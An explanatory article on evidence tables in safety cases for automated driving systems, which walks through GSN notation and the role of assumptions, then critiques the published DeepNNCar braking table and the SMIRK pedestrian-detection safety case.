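# Evidence tables in autonomous driving safety cases: linking claims to tests and assumptions

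## Why a safety claim needs both evidence and assumptions

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, at least within stated conditions. It steers, brakes, accelerates, monitors the road and decides how to respond. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, uses the term for Levels 3 to 5 of the industry's scale of driving automation. A Level 2 system can also steer and control speed, but a human driver has to keep watching the road and correct it. An ADS has no such supervisor while it drives, so its developer has to show in advance that it will drive safely without one.

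Developers design each automated driving system (ADS) for a limited set of roads, speeds, weather, light and other conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Regulators have begun to ask for safety cases. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) lists a valid safety case among the requirements in the draft of the global ADS rules. A UN forum adopted those rules in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

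An evidence table records such an argument. Each row lists one claim, the type of evidence for it, and the assumptions under which that evidence supports the claim. One published example has fourteen rows.

### A pedestrian, a camera and a stopping distance

In an illustrative case, a self-driving car is travelling at 40 km/h towards a pedestrian crossing the road. The developer claims that the camera detects the pedestrian in time for the car to stop. A claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false, so this one needs a figure for "in time". At 40 km/h, the car covers 11.1 metres every second. If half a second passes between detection and braking, the car travels 5.6 metres before it starts to slow. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 8.8 metres, which is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. The total is 14.4 metres, so the camera has to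 detect the pedestrian from at least 15 metres away, rounded up.

The evidence might be a track test in which a car drives repeatedly at a pedestrian dummy while instruments log the distance at which the camera first detects it. The argument is the reasoning that joins this evidence to the claim. Here, the camera detected the dummy at 15 metres or more in nearly every run, and the car needs 14.4 metres to stop, so the camera detects pedestrians in time. The weak step, which most readers would accept without question, is the inference from a dummy on a test track to people on public roads.

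Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, uses diagrams with a separate shape for each part of an argument like this. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), maintained by members of the UK-based Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines the shapes.

| GSN element | Shape | In the pedestrian example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | "The camera detects a crossing pedestrian in time for the car to stop" |
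| Strategy (how supporting claims establish a claim) | Parallelogram | "Argument by comparing detection distance with stopping distance" |
| Solution (a reference to evidence) | Circle | "Track test report, detection distances" |
| Context | Rounded box | "'Pedestrian' means any person on foot, child or adult" |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | "The camera lens is clean" |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | "A dummy spares live pedestrians the risk of a failed test" |

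Arrows with solid heads run down the page from a claim to whatever supports it. Here they lead from the top claim to the strategy, then to two smaller claims about detection distance and stopping distance, and from each of those to a circle that points to a test report. Arrows with hollow heads run sideways to context, assumptions and justifications. A goal has to be a full sentence because it must be capable of being true. A solution has to be a noun phrase because a test report is not itself a claim, though somebody can use it to support one.

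SCSC define an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Once an author attaches it to a claim or a strategy, it covers the whole argument underneath, and nobody needs to repeat it lower down. That keeps the diagram tidy. It also means that in a large safety case an assumption near the top can sit many pages away from the test result that relies on it. A row in an evidence table puts the two back side by side:

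| Claim | Evidence type | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| At 40 km/h, the camera detects a crossing pedestrian from 15 m or more | Track test with a dummy | The lens is clean; the light is as good as on the test day; the car runs the same trained model as the test car; real pedestrians are no harder to detect than the dummy |

### What a test supports: "if A holds, C holds"

A track test happens on a particular day with a particular car, so it supports a safety claim only under the conditions the testers took for granted. To establish the claim itself, someone also has to show that those conditions hold, and repeating the same test will not do that. Ten thousand more runs with a clean lens, for example, would give no information about how the car performs with a dirty one.

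In the braking half of the example, a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared needs a dry road. On a wet road that allows only 4, the car needs 21 metres to stop. If the camera detects the pedestrian at 15 metres, as the developer claimed, the car is still doing about 25 km/h when it reaches them. Every figure in the track report is still correct. SCSC warns reviewers that in cases like this it is easy to attack evidence that is valid in its own right, when the fault lies in what the author inferred from it.

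The field's international vocabulary standard, 15026-1, includes assumptions in its central definition. It defines an assurance argument as an artefact that links "tangible evidence and assumptions" to give a convincing and valid argument for a claim in a given context (ISO/IEC/IEEE, *Systems and software engineering*, 2025). A safety case is an assurance case about safety. The often-repeated phrase "explicit assumptions" comes from an older text of the companion standard, 15026-2, which lists them alongside evidence as the basis of the argument (ISO/IEC, *Systems and software engineering*).

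An argument is valid, in the logician's sense used here, if the truth of all its premises would guarantee the truth of its conclusion, whether or not the premises are in fact true. For an assurance case, ISO/IEC/IEEE also require the argument to be sound, which means that it is valid and all its premises are true. If a developer assumes clean lenses but its cars have dirty ones, its assurance argument can still be valid, but it isn't sound, so the developer doesn't have an assurance case.

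### Requirements, context and ODD limits

Only some of the conditions engineers write down are assumptions. Others are requirements, which someone on the project has to meet, such as "the brakes shall bite within half a second of detection". The team can build to a requirement and then test whether it succeeded. An assumption is a condition the developer relies on without building anything to make it true.

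Context defines the terms in a claim and sets its scope. A definition of "pedestrian" that leaves out wheelchair users may be a bad choice, but no event on the road can make it false. SCSC's *GSN and SACM*, which translates GSN into a standard data model for assurance cases, turns an assumption into a claim labelled "assumed" and context into an argument asset. However, GSN also allows context to be a statement, which nothing lower in the argument may contradict. An author can therefore put a factual claim such as "all streets in the service area have working lamps" in a context box, where a reviewer who checks only the assumption ovals will miss it.

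An ODD limit, such as "the ADS drives only in dry weather", is a design decision. Enforcing it creates further claims that need their own evidence, namely that the car detects rain and that it stops driving soon enough. Dry weather does not guarantee dry asphalt, since a burst pipe or a street-cleaning lorry can wet it, so the figure of 7 metres per second squared is still an assumption inside the ODD. Conditions can also change while the car is operating correctly, which may be why a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, part of the UN work on ADS rules, replaced the word "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions".

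An assumption can become a claim during a project. "The lens is clean" is an assumption while the developer merely relies on it. If the developer adds a dirt sensor and a washer jet, the safety case gains a requirement that the jet shall clear the lens, a claim that it does, a test to run, and a new assumption that the washer tank has fluid in it. Such changes still leave assumptions, but ideally ones that are easier to check. Adelard, a firm that makes software for writing safety cases, says a statement may also be left as an assumption because a different party has to settle it. For example, the company that runs the fleet is responsible for filling the washer tank.

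### The role of UL 4600

UL 4600 is an American safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, and it was written with outside parties such as fleet operators in mind. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers an "item" instead of a vehicle, because safety may depend on infrastructure, services and support processes that aren't normally considered part of the car. Its scope includes maintenance and the item's interactions with pedestrians, but not the vigilance of a human driver, since these vehicles don't need a driver.

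UL 4600 standardises the safety argument, so a car cannot pass it the way it passes a crash test. "We're not standardizing the product," the engineer Phil Koopman told the trade press when the first edition appeared in April 2020, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Developers have to produce a safety case made of claims, argument and evidence, and the standard gives long lists of prompts about matters the design team ought to have considered. UL Standards & Engagement, the standard's publisher, gives mud on a sensor and a pedestrian who steps out unexpectedly as examples. For each prompt, the safety case should record how the system responds, the timing assumptions, the evidence behind the response and the risk that remains.

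Among older car standards, *ISO 26262* covers hardware and software failures, and *ISO 21448* covers systems that work as built but whose functions are inadequate. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) judges both standards insufficient for Levels 3 to 5 and treats UL 4600 as one of the standards that close the gap.

UL 4600 only partly closes the gap. It describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and its prompt lists as non-exhaustive. A developer who conforms has set out an argument in a form that others can examine, but conformance does not establish whether an assumption in that argument, such as a clean lens, is true. SCSC gives the same caution about GSN, which documents an argument without making it true. Similarly, the older version of ISO/IEC 15026-2 specifies how an assurance case is structured and what it must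 contain, but sets no requirements for the quality of the contents.

### What an occasional failure of an assumption costs

Few assumptions are simply true or false for the whole life of a fleet. Lenses are clean on most days. The overall failure rate then depends on how often the assumption fails and on how badly the system performs when it does:

P(failure) = P(failure | A) × P(A) + P(failure | not A) × P(not A)

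The vertical bar means "given". The first product covers encounters in which A holds, and the second covers the rest. A test under condition A measures only P(failure | A).

Let A be the assumption "the lens is clean", and let a failure mean that the camera does not detect a pedestrian in time. Suppose the camera fails in 1 in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians when the lens is clean and in 2% when it is dirty, and that the lens is dirty in 5% of encounters. These numbers are invented for illustration.

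P(failure) = 0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.000095 + 0.001 = 0.001095

The total miss rate is about 0.11%, or roughly one pedestrian in 900, which is eleven times the tested rate. More than 90% of the misses come from the 5% of encounters that the test left out. Improving the camera's performance only with a clean lens would hardly help, because even a tested miss rate of zero would leave the total at 0.1%. But if the lens were dirty in only 1% of encounters, the total would fall to about 0.03%. The total would stay within twice the tested rate only if the lens were dirty in no more than about 0.5% of encounters.

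The 5% has to be a share of encounters with pedestrians. A share of driving hours could be badly misleading if lenses get dirty mainly on wet evenings when people in dark coats are walking home. The formula also treats lenses as either clean or dirty, but dirt varies by degree, so a developer has to decide how much counts as "not A". P(failure | not A) is often unknown because nobody tested with dirty lenses. In that case, the only value certain not to understate the risk is 1, which puts the total probability of failure at about 5%.

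### False, unstated and unchecked assumptions

Suppose the table lists the assumption "the lens is clean", but the fleet's lenses are often dirty. The argument is still valid but no longer sound, and the track test no longer supports the claim about the fleet. The claim may still be true, perhaps because a radar detects the pedestrians the camera misses, but the developer has not shown it. Because the assumption is stated, anyone who learns about the dirty lenses can search the table for every row that depends on clean ones.

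An unstated assumption does more harm. Without "the lens is clean" among its premises, the argument as written is invalid, because the test result could be true and the claim false. It is invalid even if every lens in the fleet is clean. A reviewer has no line in the table to question, and the depot has no reason to inspect lenses. Readers will take 1 in 10,000 as the miss rate on the road, ignoring the second half of the formula.

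An argument that rests on a true but unchecked assumption may be sound. However, ISO/IEC/IEEE define assurance as "grounds for justified confidence", and a lucky guess about P(A) gives no such grounds. An assumption that is unsubstantiated in the GSN sense may still have good support outside the argument, for example in a depot's inspection log. The regulatory lifecycle in HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) includes a monitoring phase that uses data from vehicles in service to validate the safety case's assumptions and find where something needs fixing. Without such data, an assumption that was true at launch can become false when the fleet moves to a muddier depot, with nothing in the safety case to show the change.

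## A published table read row by row

The fourteen-row table appears in *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020), by Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues. It covers DeepNNCar, a remote-control car about a tenth the size of a real one, which drives itself around an indoor track. The car has a camera, a LIDAR (which measures distances with laser light), a sensor that counts wheel revolutions, and a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer that runs the software.

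The safety case concerns automatic emergency braking. Two of these cars drive one behind the other, and when a collision is imminent, the rear car must override its other controls and brake as hard as it can. A failure wouldn't hurt anyone, but the car has the same chain of parts as a full-size ADS (sensors, software that interprets their readings, and software that acts on the result). The table is also short enough to check by hand.

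### Five columns and fourteen rows

Each row covers one part of the car. Besides the claim, the evidence type and the assumptions, it gives the part's function, such as sensing or braking, and names the component itself. These two extra columns help a program match each row to a diagram of the car and find out what that part depends on. Six of the rows, shortened, are:

| Row | Claim | Evidence type | Function | Component | Assumptions |
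|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Captures an image of the leader at 0.1–1 m | Hardware and software testing | Sensing | Camera | Light above 100 lumens; leader at 0.1–1 m; power is on |
| G2 | Gives the distance of obstacles at 0–12 m, 0–359° | Hardware and software testing | Sensing | LIDAR | Leader within scan range; scan motor works; power is on |
| G5 | Detects a car in images at 0.1–1 m | Software testing | Detection | Object detection | Camera frame arrives; neural network's weights are correct |
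| G8 | Gives the distance of obstacles at 0–12 m, 150–180° | Software testing | State estimation | Obstacle distance | Obstacle at 0–12 m |
| G12 | Provides a reverse signal to brake the car | Software testing | Braking | Braking manager | Track surface allows braking |
| G14 | Applies control signals at 100 Hz | Hardware and software testing | Driving | Signal applicator | Wiring is correct; Raspberry Pi has power |

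The other eight rows cover the wheel sensor (G3), lane detection (G4), current speed (G6), position on the track (G7), wheel slip (G9), two alternative steering programs (G10 and G11) and the driving manager (G13), which issues the steering and speed signals. Ten of the fourteen rows rely on software testing alone. Only G12 has braking as its function.

Some of the assumptions are easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether the camera has power, but checking that a neural network's weights are correct takes more work, starting with defining "correct". Other assumptions only repeat the claim. In G1, the claim is that the camera captures a leader between 0.1 and 1 metre away, and the assumption is that the leader is between 0.1 and 1 metre away. The wheel sensor's row includes the assumption that a plastic piece on the wheel can block the sensor, which is probably how the sensor counts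 revolutions rather than a fault.

### Link, Seal and Expand

Ramakrishna and colleagues compiled the table as input for a tool that builds a GSN safety case from a single top claim. They had not yet integrated the tool's components, so their braking example illustrates the procedure but does not measure how well a finished tool performs. A person writes the top claim, and the tool then repeats three operations.

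Seal searches the table for evidence that supports a claim. If the evidence is sufficient, the tool closes the claim and stops exploring that branch. Evidence is sufficient when it supports the claim directly and the claim is not divided into smaller claims. If several pieces of evidence qualify, the tool picks the one with the highest confidence score, which is based on an expert's assessment.

When Seal cannot close a claim, Expand splits it into smaller ones, using diagrams that show which components each part of the car needs. For example, obstacle detection needs an image, so the claim about obstacle detection leads to the claim about the camera.

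Link records the claims the tool has already closed. When one of them appears in another branch, the tool reuses the evidence and skips the search. This saves work, but a single bad row can undermine several branches.

Ramakrishna and colleagues call a claim "orphaned" when it has too little evidence and the search cannot get any further. The tool then stops, and nobody can argue the top claim until someone supplies new evidence. Similarly, in GSN the author labels the goal "undeveloped", and the standard data model for assurance cases has a flag called "needsSupport", as *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) explains. Marking a claim as orphaned is useful because it identifies a missing test. But the tool can only orphan a claim that is already in the table or that it can derive from the diagrams, so the search will finish without any other claims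 that nobody thought of.

### From the braking claim to the sensors

The top claim is that the follower keeps a safe distance from the leader. The expert splits it into two cases, a stationary leader and a moving leader. (A stationary follower does not need to brake.) The tool then produces the tree below, in which each claim depends on the claims indented under it.

- Emergency braking works
  - Obstacle distance (G8)
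    - LIDAR (G2)
  - Obstacle detection (G5)
    - Camera (G1)
  - Braking manager (G12)
    - Wheel slip (G9), which needs current speed (G6), which needs the wheel sensor (G3)
    - Current speed (G6), which needs the wheel sensor (G3)
    - Obstacle distance (G8), which needs the LIDAR (G2)
    - Position (G7), only when both cars are moving, which needs lane detection (G4), which needs the camera (G1)

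The tool works down the tree one level at a time. It finds no evidence for the top claim, so it splits the claim into G8, G5 and G12, all of which must hold. These have no evidence either, so it splits them again. On the next pass it closes the camera and LIDAR claims, which have direct test evidence. It then closes the wheel sensor's claim and reuses that evidence to close the claim about current speed. Lane detection takes longest because it leads back to the camera. Every branch ends in evidence and there are no orphan claims after six passes, counting the manual first pass of compiling the table and writing the top claim.

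The published trace contains a mistake. On the third pass the braking manager depends on the wheel sensor (G3), but on the fourth the tool looks up current speed (G6) instead. The branch closes either way, since current speed depends on the wheel sensor, but the assumptions differ. G6 assumes that the software converts revolutions to speed correctly, and the braking manager relies on that assumption only if it uses speed in metres per second rather than raw revolutions.

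### Tests that drop out of the argument

The evidence type for G5, G8 and G12 is software testing, yet the tool finds no evidence for any of them. This is probably because the three claims break down further, so their tests do not meet Seal's definition of "sufficient". Only the claims about the camera, the LIDAR and the wheel sensor are resolved by their own evidence anywhere in the trace.

This leaves a gap in the finished safety case. The claim that the software detects the leader rests on the claim that the camera captures an image of it, but a good image of a car does not show that a neural network will recognise the car. The table lists a test of the network, but that test no longer appears in the argument. The claim about the braking manager has the same problem. It rests on accurate speeds, distances and positions, which do not show that the manager sends the braking signal when it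 should.

A fairly simple fix is for Expand to keep the component's own test as one of the parts when it splits a claim. Obstacle detection would then need both a usable image from the camera and a test in which the network finds the car in images of that quality.

The trace also never reaches the signal applicator (G14), which passes control signals to the motors. The table lists its function as "driving", which may be why a search that starts from braking misses it. If the wire to the drive motor comes loose while the car is rolling towards the leader, the car will not brake, even if the camera, the LIDAR and the wheel sensor all work and the braking manager sends its signal. Every supporting claim in the finished safety case would still be true.

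### A reversed inequality and a wider range of light

Ramakrishna and colleagues print the top claim as a formula:

d_min ≥ d_t ∧ obj

Here d_t is the LIDAR's distance reading at time t, d_min is the minimum safe distance, ∧ means "and", and obj is true when the follower has detected a car. Taken literally, the formula requires the follower to stay at the minimum safe distance or closer. This contradicts the paper's explanation that the measured distance must always be greater than d_min. The printed formula would make sense as the condition for triggering the brakes, and perhaps it came from there.

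Reversing the inequality does not fully repair the claim. In the paper's description, the car stops when the obstacle is closer than d_min. By then the gap is already too small, and it keeps shrinking while the follower slows down. The corrected claim would therefore be false every time the brakes were needed. The distance that triggers braking has to be larger than the distance the cars must keep. The measured gap can also differ from the actual one. If the LIDAR overestimated distances, d_t could stay above d_min until the cars touched.

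The figures for light do not match either. In tests under different lighting, the camera worked best in even light of 800 to 1,000 lumens, but the assumption in G1 is only "above 100 lumens". Both could be right if the camera works best at 800 and well enough at 100, but Ramakrishna and colleagues give no result for 100. The row also doesn't mention whether the light must be even, and it sets no upper limit.

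An upper limit on light matters on this track. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019), an earlier paper by Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues about the same car, reports that strong light reflects off the tarpaulin floor and makes lane detection fail. The lane-detection row assumes a track without glare, but the camera row, on which lane detection depends, would still allow any amount of light.

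The LIDAR's row also omits a condition. Tests indoors and outdoors showed that the LIDAR was accurate and reliable in smaller indoor rooms, but G2 does not list "indoors" among its assumptions.

### What the table has no column for

Lane detection (G4) is a good row for seeing what is missing, because the 2019 paper contains some of the data. The claim is that the module detects lanes and the orientation of the track, and the evidence type is "S/W Testing". A fuller row might add these entries, of which the version and the owner are invented:

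| Missing column | Possible entry for lane detection |
|---|---|
| Result | Correct label for 89.6% of images |
| Sample size | 3,000 images |
| Software version | Release 1.3, with its brightness and edge thresholds |
| Owner | The person who sets up the track lighting |
| If the assumption fails | The car stops when it detects neither lane |

At 89.6% accuracy, the module mislabelled about 312 of the 3,000 images, or roughly one in ten. That may be good enough for a toy car that checks its position several times a second. But the wording in the table would be the same if the module had mislabelled only three images, so readers need the result to understand the claim.

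The sample size shows how far to trust the result. If the images were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 1 percentage point with 3,000 images and about 11 points with 30. Consecutive frames from one lap are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Listing the software version would tell readers which version of the car was tested. Ramakrishna and colleagues measured how long DeepNNCar took to process an image and set its controls. It took about 80 milliseconds on average with either of its two steering programs alone, and 130 with a blend of both. The blend took over 60% longer, so a timing result for a car running one program would not hold for the same car running both.

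An assumption's owner is the person who checks that it still holds. The software can confirm that a camera frame has arrived, but someone has to keep glare off the track, and the table doesn't indicate who.

The last missing column would show what the car does when an assumption fails. DeepNNCar partly covers this for lane detection, since it issues a stop signal when it finds neither lane. Glare could defeat that safeguard because the lane detector keeps only the brightest pixels, so a reflection might look like a lane and the car would keep driving.

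Without results and sample sizes, a reviewer cannot check whether the evidence is enough, which is the most important judgement in the method. Ramakrishna and colleagues leave that judgement to the developer, and *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points out that GSN offers little guidance on it. The standard data model has places for some of the missing details, including the people involved, the technique they used and the date someone changed a file, but a developer still has to fill them in.

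### Whether the rows settle the braking claim

Suppose that all fourteen claims are true and all their assumptions hold. It still does not follow that the follower stops in time.

Take a stationary leader and a follower that approaches at 1 metre per second, the top of the range in the current-speed row. Obstacle detection works at up to 1 metre, so the follower has 1 metre in which to stop. The stopping distance adds up as in the 40 km/h example, so with speed v, delay t and deceleration a, the follower stops in time only if

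v × t + v² / (2a) ≤ 1 metre

The table gives neither the delay t nor the deceleration a. If the delay is 130 milliseconds, the average from the 2019 paper, the follower travels 0.13 metres before it starts to slow and then needs a deceleration of at least 0.57 metres per second squared.

The true delay could be much longer. Ramakrishna and colleagues assess the LIDAR at two and four scans a second, and at two scans a second a distance reading can be half a second old. Adding the processing time brings the delay to 0.63 seconds and raises the required deceleration to 1.35 metres per second squared. If the delay reached one second, the follower would hit the leader before the brakes came on. The processing time of 130 milliseconds is also an average, and the actual time varies with the computer's load and temperature, partly because the Raspberry Pi reduces its clock speed above 70°C. The figure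 comes from a steering experiment without the obstacle-detection network, which would add to the computer's load.

The table's only support for the braking claim is G12's assumption that the track surface allows braking. That assumption has no number in it and takes for granted much of what the safety case is supposed to establish. The claim may well be true, since a small car on a dry indoor floor can probably slow down at 1.35 metres per second squared.

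The row for the driving manager (G13) is hard to read because it gives the speed limit as a signal between 15.58% and 15.62%. According to the 2019 paper, this limits the car to 0.65 metres per second. At that speed and with the longer delay, a deceleration of 0.36 is enough, almost three quarters less than the car would need without the limit. However, the current-speed row goes up to 1 metre per second, and the trace never reaches the driving manager, so the safety case gets no benefit from the limit.

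The 2019 paper handles a similar problem better. To stay on the track, the car has to start turning at least 0.09 metres before the edge, so its software limits the speed to 0.09 metres divided by the current processing time. The limit is 0.69 metres per second at 130 milliseconds, and it falls when processing slows down. In one experiment, the average speed fell from 0.42 to 0.34 metres per second after the car handed some of its computing to another machine over Wi-Fi. The braking table has no row that records a measured delay and its effect on driving, and the tool could not report a row that nobody wrote as an orphan.

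### What later tools automated

Before the 2020 method, *Resolute* (2014) had already tried to automate this work by introducing a language for generating assurance cases from models of a system's architecture. Ramakrishna and colleagues credit it with updating the safety case when the model changes and checking for violated assumptions, although people still had to write the claims and rules. Their own method also needs a developer to link each test to a component, decide whether the evidence is sufficient and write every assumption.

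Later tools mostly automated the production of evidence. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case for a car that parks itself. Sorokin and colleagues wrote the structure of the case as a set of logical rules, and a program called the Evidential Tool Bus worked through the rules and ran a testing tool to produce evidence. The program labels each result with a hash, a code computed from a file's contents, which serves part of the purpose of a version column. When a requirement changes, the program re-runs the claims that depend on it directly, and re-runs claims further along the chain only if the results have changed. Sorokin and colleagues note that DeepNNCar's tool has no such mechanism. They still had to write and check the rules by hand, and they did not establish whether the testing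 tool had missed any failures.

The result column has also become easier to fill, at least for mathematical checks of software. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a model of a robot's software against its requirements and writes the method, the claim and the outcome into the assurance case. It records failures as well as passes, and a new check replaces the old record. In four case studies, writing the evidence took about a tenth of a second. Engineers still do the slow parts, which are fitting each requirement into a template, working out why a check failed and reviewing the finished case. Because the system verifies only models of software, it could show that a braking manager always sends its signal but not how well the tyres grip.

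Some researchers now use large language models to write more of the argument. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) proposes using a model to fill in standard templates with the details of a particular system, a job that experts find tedious and error-prone. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) warns that this raises new problems of trust, traceability and bias, and that readers may struggle to tell a generated case from one written by a person. A language model could easily add a row for DeepNNCar's stopping distance with a plausible figure for the deceleration, but someone would still have to measure the deceleration by braking the car on the track.

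## Writing claims that a test can decide

"The system detects pedestrians reliably" is a poor claim for an evidence table, because no test could prove it wrong. If the camera missed one pedestrian in twenty, its developer could still call the system reliable. A testable claim names a component, a measurable property, a threshold, a range of conditions and a software version. Anyone who reads the test report can then tell whether the component passed.

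In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published an unusually complete set of such claims. They built SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator, and wrote a safety case for its machine-learning component. SMIRK is a demonstration, and RISE, the Swedish research institute that hosts the code, forbids its use in real vehicles. It only brakes and leaves the rest of the driving to a human (Level 1), so it isn't an ADS. But an ADS also has to detect pedestrians, and few developers publish their requirements, test data and results together.

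### From a hazard to a threshold

Borg and colleagues held a workshop on how SMIRK could cause harm and identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake hard when no pedestrian is in the way, which they call ghost braking. For a missed pedestrian, the path from hazard to threshold has four steps:

1. Hazard: SMIRK misses a pedestrian and the car hits them.
2. System requirement: SMIRK starts emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
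3. Component requirement: the recognition component identifies the pedestrian whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds.
4. Performance requirement: the component misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.

The words "only if" in the system requirement deal with ghost braking. Without them, a car that braked all the time would pass.

The component requirement covers "all valid scenarios", so a single miss would refute it and no number of successful tests could confirm it. The performance requirement allows some misses, which makes it possible to pass or fail. It still leaves out details that a tester needs, but the rest of the safety case supplies them:

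| Part of the claim | Vague version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The system | SMIRK's pedestrian detector, combined with its anomaly detector |
| Property | Detects pedestrians reliably | Share of images in which it misses the pedestrian |
| Threshold | None | At most 7% |
| Conditions | Normal driving | One upright pedestrian within 50 m, on or near a rural road, in clear daylight |
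| Version | The current one | The published trained model, with its confidence threshold set to 0.448 |

The confidence threshold is the score above which the detector counts an object as a pedestrian. It belongs in the claim because changing it changes the results even if the model stays the same. Retraining the model would also require a new version entry and new results.

### A deliberately small ODD

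SMIRK's ODD covers driving at up to 70 km/h on single-lane asphalt roads through open green fields, with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a constant direction at less than 15 km/h. The weather is clear, the sun is overhead and there is no dirt on the sensors. Borg and colleagues chose these ideal conditions so that they could finish a whole safety case. They followed AMLAS, a University of York guide to building safety cases for machine learning, which still calls for 34 separate documents and other items.

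Within this ODD, the radar first detects an object and estimates the time to collision. If that is less than four seconds, a neural network called YOLOv5s looks for pedestrians in the camera image and draws a box around any it finds. An anomaly detector then checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training data. After a final check against simple rules, such as that a pedestrian must be on the ground, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

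The simulator also produced all the test images. Borg and colleagues put each of eight simulated people through 616 scenarios that varied walking speed, direction and distance. They added 100 scenarios with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, which SMIRK should ignore. The camera car stood still throughout, and the scenery hardly varied apart from the clouds. Using a result from these images therefore means assuming that neither the car's motion nor a more cluttered background would make detection harder.

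Three people and two shapes were reserved for the final test to keep it independent: a woman in business clothes, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid. None of these appeared in the training images. Engineers from a company other than the one that led the model's development ran the test on 208,884 images.

### Results against each threshold

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
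|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector also had to place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position, and its largest error was 12.8 cm. It had to process at least ten images a second, or one every 100 milliseconds, and the slowest image in the system tests took 51.6 milliseconds.

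SMIRK did not meet its requirement for runs of five images as written, although Borg and colleagues report that it met every requirement. In 99% of such runs, SMIRK must miss the pedestrian no more than once, so at most 1% can have two or more misses. The results table uses a limit of 3% instead. SMIRK had two or more misses in 2.3% of runs, which is within the table's limit but above the requirement's. Borg and colleagues do not explain the difference, which may be a simple slip. In an evidence table, the threshold should appear once, in the claim, and the test report should refer back to it.

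The requirement to identify 93% of pedestrians has a different problem, which is that it doesn't specify which of several meanings of "accuracy" it uses. Borg and colleagues divided the number of correct detections by the number of all images within 80 metres, including nearly 5,900 with no pedestrian, and got 94.4%. Counting only images with a pedestrian would have given 98.0%. SMIRK passes either way, but with a limit of 95% the verdict would have depended on the definition.

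### What the anomaly detector costs

SMIRK would have exceeded the limit on false positives without its anomaly detector. The pedestrian detector alone produced 330 false positives within 80 metres, about twice the limit, and some were pyramids that it classified as people.

The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. It does this well only for images like those it was trained on, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests an unfamiliar object. In that case, SMIRK rejects the detection and does not brake. The anomaly detector removed every false positive caused by a shape, leaving 23 false positives in total.

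SMIRK's anomaly detector also rejected real pedestrians. Misses within 50 metres rose from 165 images to 2,927, so SMIRK avoided 307 false positives but added 2,762 misses. Whether that is acceptable depends on the driver. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but also as highly controllable because the driver can still brake, whereas they rated ghost braking as almost uncontrollable. An ADS has no driver to step in, so a developer who reused the detector in one could not reuse this reasoning.

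Borg and colleagues also split the results into slices, which are subsets of the images such as running pedestrians, women or children. The anomaly detector wrongly rejected 2,762 pedestrian images, and 2,546 of them showed the construction worker. All of these rejections happened within 50 metres, where each of the three people appears in about 29,000 images. SMIRK therefore missed the construction worker in about 9% of images at that range, above the 7% limit, even though the overall miss rate was 3.2%. The training images showed only people in casual or business clothes, so the anomaly detector probably treated work clothes as unfamiliar.

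The paper identifies children as the most troublesome slice and shows that SMIRK meets the limits for them, with a miss rate of 0.81% within 50 metres. It gives no such figure for the construction worker. SMIRK must identify pedestrians regardless of appearance, but this requirement has no threshold of its own. A claim that SMIRK misses no more than 7% of images of *each* type of pedestrian would have failed, and the developers would have known to add construction workers to the training data.

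The definition of a slice matters. The "occluded" slice contains pedestrians whose bounding box touches the edge of the image, so they are entering or leaving the camera's view. SMIRK missed 22% of them. The slice has no images of pedestrians stepping out from behind a parked van, who would also be occluded in the ordinary sense, and the ODD has no parked vans.

### Why an accurate detector can still be unsafe

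Besides testing single images, Borg and colleagues ran the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. They chose these from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions, such as a fast car and a distant child, occurred at least once. In all 25 encounters, SMIRK started braking as soon as the predicted time to collision fell below four seconds. It also did not brake for a shape in any of 13 further scenarios. Only four of the 25 encounters involved the construction worker, too few to expose a problem that affects 9% of images.

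Two of the 25 still ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres from a car travelling at 11 m/s, and the car hit them at 3.1 m/s. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s (58 km/h), which hit them at 15.99 m/s.

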